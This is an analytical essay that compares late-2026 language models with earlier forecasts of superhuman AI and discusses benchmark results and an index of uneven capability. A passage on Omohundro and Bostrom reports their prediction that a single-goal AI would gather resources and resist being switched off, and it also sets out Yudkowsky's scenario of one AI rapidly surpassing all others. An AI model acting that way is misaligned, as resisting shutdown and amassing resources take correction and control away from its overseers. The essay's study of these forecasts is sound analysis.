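# How today's language models compare with earlier forecasts of superhuman AI

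## What the earlier forecasts described and how to check them

Superintelligence is the usual word for an intellect that far outperforms the best humans in practically every field. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined it roughly this way in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), and others had been describing such machines under other names for more than thirty years. Most of the well-known descriptions are older than today's leading systems, which are language models: neural networks that developers train first to predict text and then to answer, reason and act, often with images and software tools as well. Early writers had little or nothing like these systems to examine, but readers today can compare the descriptions with them.

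### Date and form

A forecast of superintelligence can concern when it will arrive or what it will be like. The two are easy to confuse because the same people made both. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the mathematician I. J. Good reasoned that a machine able to far surpass any person in every intellectual activity could also design better machines than people can. This would lead to an "intelligence explosion" that would soon leave human intelligence far behind. He also thought it more likely than not that someone would build such a machine before the end of the twentieth century. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge later quoted both claims together in his essay *Technological Singularity*.

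The twentieth century ended without the machine that Good thought "more probable than not" by then. That counts only mildly against his timing, since the phrase leaves plenty of room for a miss, and it has no bearing on whether the first such machine will design its successors. Bostrom's 1998 paper also gives a date, the first third of the twenty-first century, which ends around 2033. A forecaster can be right about the date and wrong about the machine, or the reverse, so the comparison with language models uses the forecasts' descriptions of the machine rather than their dates.

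Takeoff speed is the time between the first AI of about human level and the first superintelligence. *Superintelligence 6*, a post for an online reading group on Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), covers the chapter in which he treats it as a separate question from when human-level AI will arrive. Someone may think human-level AI is a century away and still expect superintelligence to follow within a weekend. Although takeoff speed is a length of time, it belongs with the forecasts about AI's form, because it depends on who does the improving and how hard each further step is, and both are facts about the kind of system, regardless of the year it arrives.

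### Four pictures

The roboticist Hans Moravec, in *Mind Children* (1988), and the economist Robin Hanson, in *The Age of Em* (2016), described machine minds made from human brains. Moravec imagined a robot surgeon moving a patient's mind into a computer piece by piece. Hanson described an economy of emulations, which are software copies of particular people's brains. Each emulation thinks as the original person would, but faster, and can be copied as many times as the hardware allows.

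Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, expected something less like a person. His *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) described general ability as a growing collection of task-focused systems, or "comprehensive AI services", including services that develop new services. By the definition given on the forum LessWrong, a service delivers bounded results for some task, with bounded resources and in bounded time. Drexler's standard example is translation, where the task ends once the system has returned the translated text.

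The computer scientist Steve Omohundro, in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), and Bostrom, in his 2014 book, reasoned about a system that picks whichever action best serves one fixed objective. The objective can be trivial, as in Bostrom's most famous example, a machine that makes as many paperclips as possible. They predicted that such a system would gather resources and resist being switched off, since both help with nearly any goal.

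Good's paper gave rise to the scenario in which one AI improves itself until it surpasses everyone else. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, the scenario's best-known defender, argued for it against Hanson in a long exchange of blog posts in late 2008. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts. The debaters used "foom" to mean one project's AI passing all others within hours or weeks.

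These pictures answer partly different questions, so a person can hold more than one. Bostrom and Yudkowsky both combined a fixed objective, which describes what a system wants, with self-improvement, which describes how it grows. Emulations can also be combined with rapid growth, as in Hanson's post "Emulations Go Foom" from the 2008 debate. But emulations are hard to reconcile with a fixed objective, because a faithful copy of a person would keep that person's mixed and changeable motives.

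The main disagreement is between Drexler's forecast and forecasts of a self-improving agent, and it is narrower than it looks. Drexler argued that research consists of tasks, that AI can automate them one after another, and that automating the tasks of AI research will speed up that research without any single system having to rewrite itself. The feedback loop runs through the whole industry. Agents that modify themselves remain possible on this account, but they arrive late, in a world that already has very capable services, and add little. Good's sentence about designing "even better machines" fits this account about as well as it fits Yudkowsky's, which is a reason to be careful about assigning old texts to one camp.

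### Three forms of superintelligence

Bostrom's 2014 book contains a classification that readers often mistake for a fifth forecast. In its third chapter he distinguishes three forms of superintelligence.

Bostrom defines a speed superintelligence as one that can do everything a human intellect can do, but faster by something like several orders of magnitude. His example, which *On the potential of superfast minds* (Milan, 2024) reprints, is a brain emulation running on fast hardware. At 10,000 times the speed of a brain, the emulation could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million times, it could do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day, which is about right, since eight hours times a million is about 913 years. Bostrom also says that at 10,000 times, a falling teacup would seem to take several hours to reach the carpet. That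 figure is less accurate, because a cup dropped from one metre lands in about 0.45 seconds, which would seem like an hour and a quarter. He was illustrating an idea, so the figures don't need to be exact.

In the definition the EA Forum takes from Bostrom, a collective superintelligence is made up of many smaller intellects whose joint performance vastly exceeds that of any current cognitive system across many very general domains. Bostrom's example is MegaEarth, a planet with our technology and a million times our population. If one person in ten billion has the talent of Newton or Einstein, MegaEarth has 700,000 such people alive at once.

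A group of 700,000 Einsteins might not produce anything like 700,000 times as much physics as one. A commenter on *Superintelligence 5*, the reading group's post on this chapter, claimed to have counted significant advances on four lists and found that the number per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000. He thought a scientific community could absorb only so much, however many people worked in it. His data were not online, so the figure deserves caution. Other commenters answered that earlier scientists had taken the easy discoveries. One, who had worked on graphene, said each publishable experiment was far harder than the last, and doubted that science on the scale of the 1700s could keep up today's pace. The disagreement matters for any system that gains its power from the number of minds working in it. If the bottleneck is attention and organisation,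 extra minds add little until someone fixes the organisation, whereas they still help, at a falling rate, if the bottleneck is the difficulty of the remaining problems.

A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter in kind. Bostrom describes its intelligence as at least as far above ours as ours is above that of elephants, dolphins or chimpanzees. A chimpanzee could not do algebra however fast it thought. A question in the LessWrong thread *Bostrom flies by an issue that's very important* is whether quality is just an enormous amount of speed, since a human with pencil and paper can carry out the steps of any computer program, very slowly, and so can in principle solve anything computable. Perhaps it is in principle, but Bostrom's distinction concerns what a system can do in practice, and a person who would need a million years to execute the steps, and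 would not understand the result, cannot solve the problem in practice.

None of this shows which form would come first. Bostrom holds that any of the three could eventually build the other two, so they have the same indirect reach. They differ only in what each does well directly. A speed superintelligence is good at long chains of steps, and a collective one is good at work that can be divided. *Superintelligence 5* reads the chapter as a list of ways in which intelligence can be better, and treats the choice between emulation and other AI as a separate dimension. That reading seems right. A program that gets through a book in seconds has one of the advantages of a speed superintelligence, but this doesn't confirm Hanson's or Moravec's forecasts, because the program may have nothing else in common with a copied brain.

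### How a language model is made and used

Developers train a language model in two stages. In the first, pretraining, they run an enormous body of mostly human-written text through a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. The text is split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at every position the network assigns a probability to each token that could come next. If the actual next token had probability p, the training program records an error of −log p, which is zero when p is 1 and grows without limit as p approaches 0. It then adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce the error. The network picks up a good deal of grammar, facts and habits of reasoning because they help it predict the next token. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model produces answers or series of actions, and a human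 rater, another model or an automatic check, such as running code against tests, scores them. The training program then adjusts the weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. After training, the developer runs many copies of the model at once, each on its own conversation or task. A copy can use information in its conversation or in files it can open, but its weights stay fixed, so what it works out for one user reaches the other copies only if somebody passes it on or trains a new version.

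### The surprise test

Almost any forecast looks good next to a well-chosen fact. A fairer test is whether someone who believed the forecast would have been more surprised by events than someone who believed a rival forecast. For an event E and two forecasts A and B, the ratio P(E | A) / P(E | B) measures this difference. Multiplying the odds a person gave to A over B beforehand by this ratio gives the odds they should give now. If both sides expected the event equally, the ratio is 1 and the odds don't change. For instance, everyone named so far expected computers to keep getting faster, so faster computers don't favor one forecast over another.

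The test also shows that the absence of an event can be weak evidence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a believer in one AI suddenly pulling far ahead of the others gives this a 5% chance in any given year, and a sceptic gives it none. A year without the event then has a probability of 0.95 under the believer's view and 1 under the sceptic's, so it takes between thirteen and fourteen such years to halve the believer's odds. If the believer expects the event only once AI reaches some threshold, the years before that threshold don't change the odds. An event that does happen can be much stronger evidence. If a believer in scattered, gradual progress had put the chance of one AI suddenly pulling ahead at 1% and a rival had put it at 30%, a single occurrence would shift the odds toward the rival's view by a factor of thirty.

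Checking each forecast therefore requires a specific alternative to compare it with. The alternative to brain emulation is AI whose design isn't copied from any particular brain, and the alternative to Drexler's AI services is a single general agent. AI with a fixed objective can be compared with systems whose aims are bounded or vary with the situation. Yudkowsky's local takeoff can be compared with Hanson's view that improvements spread between projects, so that many advance together.

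The test's worst weakness is that the texts are vague. Bostrom leaves readers to interpret "much faster" sensibly. Drexler's phrase "asymptotically comprehensive" services doesn't specify when a missing service would count against him. He also acknowledges that his model is partly a description of AI development and partly a recommendation. If developers ignore the recommendation, that doesn't refute it as advice, but it does weaken the forecast that they would find it natural to follow.

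Hindsight can also make broad categories look like successful forecasts. Quillette's *‘Superintelligence,’ Ten Years On* identifies ChatGPT as one of the "oracles" of Bostrom's book, which are systems that answer questions, and OpenAI's Custom GPTs, which can trigger actions, as his "genies". It presents both as milestones that Bostrom defined and OpenAI has passed. The labels fit well enough, but Bostrom also listed "sovereigns", which act on their own, and "tools", and it is hard to think of an AI product that would fit none of the four. People who held any of the rival views would also have expected somebody to build a program that answers questions.

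Cherry-picking is the easiest error to make because the forecasters wrote so much. The volume of the 2008 debate alone has 62 chapters and more than 700 pages, and a determined reader could find a line in it to match most headlines. The best protection is to describe each forecast using its definition and stated premises, and to ignore stray remarks, whether they proved right or wrong.

Some defenders of the earlier forecasts would argue that they described mature superintelligence, so nothing built so far can test them. This objection has some force when a forecast described only the end state. It is weaker when the forecast also included premises about how superintelligence would develop, such as where ability would come from or how far one project could pull ahead, because those premises apply to present systems too.

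### What to check

Seven features separate the pictures, or at least some of them.

| Feature | What to look for | Where the pictures differ |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth | How many kinds of work one system can do | An emulation has a person's whole range from the start; a service has one task or a few |
| Evenness | Whether the system's level, measured against people, is similar across abilities | An emulation has a human profile by construction; a collection of services fills in piece by piece |
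| Speed and copying | How fast the system works, and what one more copy costs | Hardly at all: any digital mind could have both advantages |
| Learning on the job | Whether the system gets lastingly better through its own work | An emulation learns as a person does and a self-improving agent rewrites itself; Drexler places most learning in development, before use |
| Goal-directedness | Whether one aim governs what the system does in every situation | Yes for the single-goal optimiser; an emulation has human motives, and a service stops when its task is done |
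| Source of ability | Where the skill comes from | A scanned brain, research directed at particular tasks, or the system's redesign of itself |
| Concentration of progress | How far the leading project is ahead of the rest | Very far under a local takeoff; much less if progress is spread over many developers |

Adding these up into one grade per author would be a mistake. Drexler could be right about where the learning happens but wrong about how narrow the resulting systems are, and those two results would bear on different premises in his argument.

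## What current language models do better and worse than people

Language models are far ahead of people at some kinds of work and behind at others, and these areas changed a good deal during 2026. The results also depend on whether the models are compared with a member of the public, a specialist or an organisation. These are very different standards, and a headline score rarely comes with a note of which one the testers used.

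### Mathematics

FrontierMath is a collection of mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI, running from undergraduate to research level. When Epoch released the hardest part, Tier 4, in July 2025, it had 50 problems, and the best model solved about 5% of them. Metz (2026) recalls in *How ‘jagged intelligence’ can reframe the AI debate* that AI systems from Google and OpenAI answered five of the six questions at the International Math Olympiad that same summer. AI was therefore already excellent at school competitions but could solve few research problems. By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a corrected Tier 4, which OpenAI's launch announcement rounds to 98%. It then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

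The two scores come from different sets of problems. After finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, Epoch reissued Tier 4 with 43 problems in June 2026. An error can cause a right answer to be marked wrong, so the correction may account for some of the rise, but it can't account for much. Even if 42% of the original Tier 4 problems had errors and every error had this effect, a perfect solver would still have scored 58%.

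The fair comparison is with a human specialist, and few specialists could solve research problems in so many branches of mathematics. But each problem has a definite answer that a program can check, so the benchmark doesn't test deciding what is worth proving or writing a proof that others can follow. OpenAI's launch announcement also credits Astra with helping to settle long-standing open problems. That would go beyond anything the benchmark measures, but a launch announcement is not the most reliable source for such a claim.

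### Breadth of knowledge

No individual knows as much as a large language model can reproduce. *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks* (Prunty, Tešić and colleagues, 2026) treats this as background and doesn't measure it. It hardly needs measuring, since developers train the leading models on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, as Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?* points out. The models can also keep track of much longer documents than a person can while working.

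An organisation is a harder standard than one person, because a university's staff and library, for example, also cover an enormous range of subjects. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* describes a school of thought that groups language models with writing, libraries and markets as technologies for accessing what other people have learned. On that view, a model's advantage over one person is unsurprising, because a library has a similar advantage.

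Tests of knowledge can also mislead. A bar exam tests a small part of what a lawyer needs to be able to do, and examiners infer the rest because candidates who do well on that part can usually do the others. The Yale Review notes that such exams rely on the candidate not having memorised large portions of the internet. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, did very well on programming problems published before its training data ended in 2021 and much worse on later ones, which suggests that many of the earlier problems were in its training data.

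Wording can affect a model's answers more than a person's. Researchers at Apple added irrelevant details to primary-school arithmetic problems, and every model they tested did substantially worse. One problem asked how many kiwis someone had picked, and the added detail was that five of them were smaller than average. A few months after the 2025 Olympiad, the software engineer Anuradha Weeraman told several chatbots that he had to take his car to a repair shop 50 metres away and asked whether to walk or drive. They told him to walk, which would have left the car behind.

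Examples like these go out of date quickly. Metz reports that by April 2026, many of the weaknesses critics had listed in 2024 and early 2025 were gone. A particular trick question is therefore poor evidence about the newest models, although the record suggests that users will keep finding new trick questions.

### Speed and persuasion

METR is a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do on their own. It reports in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that AI agents, which are models set up to use software tools over many steps, are typically several times faster than skilled professionals on the tasks the agents complete. This is partly because agents take fewer steps. They can often write a program in one go where a programmer would revise it repeatedly, and they have less to look up. METR gives no exact ratio because the time agents take varies so much with the company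 running the model and the software around it.

The advantage is larger in reading. Scientific American's writer could upload a stack of books and get a synthesis and critique that would have taken a person weeks, though he adds that the result isn't always correct or insightful. METR's comparison calls for the same caution because it covers only successful attempts. Someone has to find the failures, and TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that an agent's work can look finished while containing mistakes that take a person considerable time to fix. When checking takes that long, using an agent may save little time overall.

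Persuasion is a more surprising strength. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026), a preprint from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, reports that AI out-persuaded debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real-money donations. Debating and canvassing both involve persuading strangers, so the result may not apply to a doctor or manager whose influence rests on years of acquaintance.

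### Unfamiliar games

In the spring of 2026, the best-known example of a task that was easy for people and nearly impossible for AI was ARC-AGI-3, a set of small turn-based games that the nonprofit ARC Prize released in March. The games come without instructions, so a player has to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning, then plan how to win. Metz wrote in April that an average, untrained person could solve all the puzzles and that the leading AI systems had mastered none.

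That weakness has largely disappeared. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the same model scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness. A harness is the program that passes the state of the game to the model and the model's moves back to the game. The Standard harness is the same for every developer's models and carries forward only the notes that the model saves. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI built for Astra. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses the history of a long game so the model can keep using it.

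The choice of harness made more difference than the amount of reasoning. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* observes that Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter with reasoning switched off, 34 points above its best result in the Standard harness. In the Standard harness it scored 35.2% with no reasoning, 17.5% with a little and 62.7% with the most. When Astra solved a game in both harnesses at the same reasoning setting, the adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens and were about 3.7 times faster. These results are consistent with a model that can usually work out the rules of a new game but loses them, or has to work them out again, when only its notes are kept.

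ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare developers, and thinks a future, fully general AI should succeed under those conditions. The adapter seems closer to the conditions people played under, since the human players kept their thoughts between moves. Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% of an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, but these scores aren't directly comparable because Sol's came from the Standard harness.

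The human players were about 500 members of the public, whom ARC Prize did not select for skill at puzzles. The human baseline for each level was the median number of actions among the players who finished it. With the adapter and the most reasoning, Astra needed fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep finishing in fewer actions than AI even after AI could complete the games. The baseline is a somewhat higher standard than an average person because it leaves out players who gave up. Since some players did give up, the statement that humans can solve every game doesn't mean that each person can.

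The games have fixed rules and definite endings. ARC Prize says they don't represent the open-endedness of the real world, and it does not claim that Astra has reached general intelligence.

### Reliability on long tasks

METR measures the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a person. It pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity to do each task as quickly as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. These professionals have about five years' experience on average. AI agents then attempt the same tasks. A model's 50% time horizon is how long people take to do tasks that METR predicts the model has a 50% chance of completing. The model may need only a fraction of that time.

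*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, the length of task a model completes half the time, and put OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes. Later that year, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 reached 4 hours 49 minutes on METR's original set of tasks, rounded to 4 hours 50 in AXRP's *47* (2026), an interview with METR's David Rein. At an 80% success rate, Claude Opus 4.5's horizon was 27 minutes, almost eleven times shorter.

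The two figures are enough to recover the curve that METR fits to a model's results. If H is the 50% horizon, t the length of a task and p the chance of success, then

log(p / (1 − p)) = b · log₂(H / t)

where b sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer. At 27 minutes p is 0.8, which makes b about 0.41. Each doubling of a task's length then cuts the odds of success by a third. A one-hour task has about a 71% chance. Pushed to 99% reliability, the formula gives a horizon of roughly seven seconds, but that is only arithmetic. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take a great many very short tasks and a few broken ones could spoil the result.

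The formula also assumes that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped that assumption and re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 models. Difficulty for AI barely changed between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time, and outside that range it rose roughly as METR assumes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Where difficulty is nearly constant, a small change in a model's success rate can also move its horizon by many minutes, so the 27-minute figure is less certain than it looks.

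A 50% success rate can mean that a model fails unpredictably or that it always fails at certain tasks. METR found both patterns in an agent running GPT-5. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, the agent succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Someone who knew which tasks were in which group could rely on the agent much more than its average success rate suggests.

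Newer models have much longer horizons. In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on a larger set of tasks, and most of the new values fell within the old margins of error. In May it estimated Claude Mythos Preview's horizon at 16 hours or more, but warned that its tasks could not reliably measure anything longer. A chart in Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* shows an 80% horizon of about 4 hours for that Anthropic model. This is about nine times the figure for Opus 4.5, so reliability is improving too, although the exact ratio deserves little weight because METR had changed the tasks.

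METR compares models with experts who are new to the job. It likens its contractors to new hires or freelancers, because they have never seen the code before and someone who worked with it daily would be quicker. The experts sometimes fail too, but METR averages only the times of their successful attempts, so a time horizon doesn't measure how much more reliable they are than the model.

### Real work and judgement

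METR chose tasks with clear instructions and results that a program can score. Most jobs have neither. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, an update from November 2026, estimates that agents working alone completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Success depended as much on the type of work as on its length. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them, and 25% at writing the code that serves models to users. The Russian report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) adds success rates of 72% for answering technical questions and 29% for building environments in which to train and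 test models.

Naam, a critic of forecasts based on METR's chart, used such records to estimate 80% horizons for real work. His estimates were about nine minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI, after he raised OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools. Horizons extrapolated from benchmarks are 41 and 33 times as long. Some of that gap was predictable, because an expert who knows the project may be up to ten times faster than METR's newcomers, so the same job counts as a much shorter task inside a company. Even a tenfold difference would leave a gap of three or four times, and messy work seems the most likely reason for it.

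He also claims that real-world ability is growing much more slowly than forecast, but this is less certain. OpenAI warns that its staff may delegate different tasks as the models improve. If they delegate harder tasks each month, the success rate will understate progress. The success rates themselves are easier to accept than their trend, and they follow the same pattern as METR's figures. At OpenAI, an agent succeeds nearly half the time on tasks of a few hours and is reliable on tasks of about 15 minutes.

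Judgement is harder to score. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November with longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which draws on MIT Technology Review, describes two of them. In one, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. In the other, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Yet METR also rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. The two verdicts are hard to reconcile unless a design can meet METR's bar without its staff finding it useful.

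Here the models are compared with people who do such work for a living and who also judge the results. A low mark could partly reflect the taste of one organisation. Still, reinforcement learning works best where a program can check whether an answer is correct, so it makes sense for models to be weaker on tasks without such a check.

### Learning that lasts

The most basic difference between models and people may be that people keep learning as they work, which these tests hardly measure. Almost anyone does a job better after a year than on the first day. A model's weights are fixed, so it can carry over from earlier work only what it can reread.

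Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 show how much a model can learn within a single game. In a separate test that let it run its own code, Astra built a new set of tools for each game. For a maze with guards, it started with a route-finding program and added others to handle combat and moving patrols. But ARC Prize measured how well a model masters one unfamiliar game, and did not test whether it improves over many games. METR runs every task six times independently, so a model can't carry anything over from one attempt to the next.

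The tenfold gap between newcomers and experts who know the project gives a rough idea of how much familiarity can help a person. A model might close some of this gap by reading all the project's files at the start of every task, which it can do far faster than any employee. It is unclear how much this would help, because much of what an experienced colleague knows was never written down. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, went further in the autumn of 2025, giving his opinion that the models of the time "generalize dramatically worse than people".

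### Computers and the physical world

OpenAI calls Astra the world's best model for computer use, which means operating ordinary software through a screen. The claim compares Astra only with other models, so Astra could still be better or worse than an office worker. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) covers computer use and self-driving as well as software. METR found similar exponential growth in other fields but very different time horizons, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. A horizon of many hours in programming is therefore weak evidence of how long a model can be trusted with a spreadsheet or a car.

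For physical tasks, the right comparison is an ordinary adult, who still does better than language models. Prunty and colleagues describe even systems that otherwise seem highly capable as fragile at perceiving and acting in natural, visually complex surroundings. One reason, according to Metz, is that the internet holds a great deal about what people do online and comparatively little about what they do offline. Language models get most of their training from material about online activity. Robots trained in other ways might do better, so this weakness is specific to language models.

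### The profile in late 2026

| Feature | Level against people | Best evidence | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research-level mathematics problems | At least equal to specialists | 97.6% on the corrected FrontierMath Tier 4 | High, for problems with checkable answers |
| Breadth of knowledge | Far above any individual | More training text than a lifetime's reading (Scientific American) | High |
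| Speed | Several times faster than professionals, when the model succeeds | Timed software tasks (METR) | Medium; no exact ratio |
| Persuading strangers | Above debate champions and canvassers | Hackenburg and colleagues | Medium; one preprint |
| Unfamiliar games | Above the typical player if the model keeps its reasoning | 99.9%, against 62.7% with notes only (ARC Prize) | High, for games with fixed rules |
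| Reliability on long tasks | Probably below experts, especially those who know the project | 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks (OpenAI) | Medium |
| Judgement | Below experts | Philosophical arguments and test design (Newsroom America) | Low to medium |
| Lasting learning | Below an ordinary adult | Weights stay fixed during use | High on the direction, low on the size |
| Operating a computer | Unclear | Rankings against other models (OpenAI) | Low |
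| Physical tasks | Below an ordinary adult | Fragile perception and action (Prunty and colleagues) | Medium |

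## How unevenness is defined, measured and explained

Language models solve research-level mathematics problems and still do worse than ordinary adults at some everyday tasks. A capability profile shows a system's level on each of many abilities instead of averaging them, which makes this mixture easier to study. The profile is jagged if its high and low points differ from those of a human profile. This matters for the earlier forecasts because a brain emulation would have a human profile, while a collection of AI services would not necessarily have one.

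### Where the idea comes from

In *Mind Children*, Moravec observed that computers could be superhuman at some tasks and struggle with others that seem basic. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026) summarise this observation, known as Moravec's paradox, in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*: high-level reasoning took relatively little computation, and low-level perception took much more.

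The word "jagged" came from a study of management consultants by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2023). They wrote of a "jagged technological frontier" because AI did some tasks easily but could not do others that seemed about as hard. According to *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), AI substantially improved the consultants' performance on some realistic tasks and worsened it on others that looked similar. The phrase therefore described AI's effect on people's work as well as what AI could do alone.

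The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy applied the word to the models themselves in July 2024, when he wrote of "jagged intelligence". His example was a leading model that answered incorrectly when asked whether 9.11 or 9.9 is bigger. O'Toole (2026) traced the expression in *Phrase*, a post to the American Dialect Society's mailing list. One of the consultant study's authors pointed Karpathy to the earlier phrase within three minutes, and Karpathy replied that he might have come across it before.

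*From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities* (Fang, Wo and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "ability inversion" for a model that looks strong on advanced tasks but is unreliable at basic operations. This term describes Karpathy's example more closely than Moravec's paradox, which doesn't apply because comparing two decimals involves no difficult perception and a pocket calculator can do it.

Some researchers also use "jagged" for a more local unevenness, in which a model answers one prompt correctly and then gives a confident wrong answer to another that looks almost the same, as with the irrelevant kiwis in Apple's arithmetic problems. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* concerns this kind. *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* (2026) lists several more senses, including unevenness across model sizes and across levels of complexity. The old forecasts described the range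 of things a machine could do and included little about its sensitivity to wording, so unevenness across abilities is the useful sense for testing those forecasts.

### An index of jaggedness

Morris and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, propose a way to put a number on unevenness across abilities. An evaluator first chooses a list of tasks, which can represent cognitive abilities such as memory, practical skills such as coding, or the jobs people actually give to AI. The evaluator then chooses a human group for comparison, either a representative sample of adults or a sample of experts. For each task i, the model's score x becomes a z-score, which is the number of human standard deviations by which it lies above or below the human average:

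z′ᵢ = max(−C, min(C, (xᵢ − μᵢ) / σᵢ))

Here μ is the human average, σ is the human standard deviation, and C is a limit, for instance 3. The limit turns any z-score above 3 into 3 and any below −3 into −3. The jaggedness index J is the standard deviation of the resulting scores over all N tasks:

J = √[(1/N) · Σ (z′ᵢ − z̄′)²]

where z̄′ is their average. J can range from 0 to C. It is 0 when a model is equally far above people, or equally far below them, at everything.

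Morris and colleagues work through an example with two of Google's own models and two tasks. The first task is the AIME, an American mathematics competition with 15 questions. The second is ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles in which the solver must infer a rule from a few examples.

| | AIME 2025 | z-score | ARC-AGI-1 | z-score | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human average (standard deviation) | 6.24 (3.5) | 0 | 64.2% (22.8) | 0 | |
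| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.20 | 1.99 | 41% | −1.02 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 14.25 | 2.29 | 75% | 0.47 | 0.91 |

With two tasks, J is half the distance between the two z-scores. The newer model improved at both tasks but more at the puzzles, so its J is about 0.6 lower. Morris and colleagues present this as an illustration of the method, and two tasks are too few to show whether Gemini became more even overall.

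The two human comparison groups also differ. Morris and colleagues compare the puzzle scores with the general human average, but the AIME scores with those of contestants, who have to qualify and whom they treat as experts. Most adults would score close to zero on the AIME, so both models would probably reach the limit of 3 if compared with them. J would then be about 2.01 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 1.26 for Gemini 3 Pro. It would still fall between the two models, but both values would be more than a third higher than with the original baseline.

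The tests' maximum scores also affect J. A perfect score corresponds to a z-score of 2.50 on AIME and 1.57 on ARC-AGI-1, so a model with perfect scores on both would have a J of 0.47 instead of 0. As a model nears full marks on both tests, its J will approach 0.47, whatever its other abilities.

### What the index misses

The limit C keeps one extraordinary result from dominating the rest, and it gives a finite score for tasks that people can't do. But it can also hide unevenness in very strong systems. Suppose a model is 4 standard deviations above people at one task and 40 above them at another. With C at 3, both scores become 3 and J is 0, the value for a perfectly even profile. Without the limit, J would be 18. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that the limit is somewhat arbitrary and suggest tying it to a human level such as the 99.9th percentile, which is about 3.1 standard deviations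 above the average. That would make the limit easier to interpret, but J would still be 0 in this example.

The limit does little harm if the purpose is to warn users where a model may fail, but it is a serious problem for anyone asking what superintelligence would look like. A system that far outperformed the best humans in every field would have a J of 0 by definition, even if its lead in mathematics were a thousand times its lead in law.

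Dividing by the human standard deviation also causes problems on tasks that nearly everyone can do, because people's scores differ very little. If adults averaged 98% with a standard deviation of one point, a model scoring 94% would be four standard deviations below them. On a test with a standard deviation of 20 points, the same four-point shortfall would be a fifth of a standard deviation. Critics look for models' weaknesses on tasks that people find easy, so the index may exaggerate the weaknesses that have attracted the most attention.

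*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay from August 2026, makes a broader objection to measurements like these. Equal differences in a benchmark score needn't reflect equal differences in ability. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), also at Google DeepMind, partly avoid this problem in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*. They propose reporting a model's position on each of ten mental faculties as the percentage of people it outperforms in a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school. This percentage depends only on the order of the scores, but it has a ceiling, since a model slightly better than everyone and one vastly better would both be at 100%. The profiles they have published so far are hypothetical, because existing tests leave large gaps in areas such as attention, learning and social cognition.

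Another objection is that jaggedness reflects people as much as machines. Morris and colleagues agree that the concept is "inherently anthropocentric". Because no person is equally good at everything, they compare models with the average of a group, and a model with the same peaks and valleys as the group counts as smooth. By this standard, an individual person would not count as smooth. If people's standardised scores on any two tests have a correlation of r, the variance of one person's scores around their own average is about 1 − r when there are many tests. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) reports that a single factor typically accounts for 40–60% of the variance in human test scores, which implies an r of roughly 0.4 to 0.6. A typical person would then have a J of about 0.6 to 0.8.

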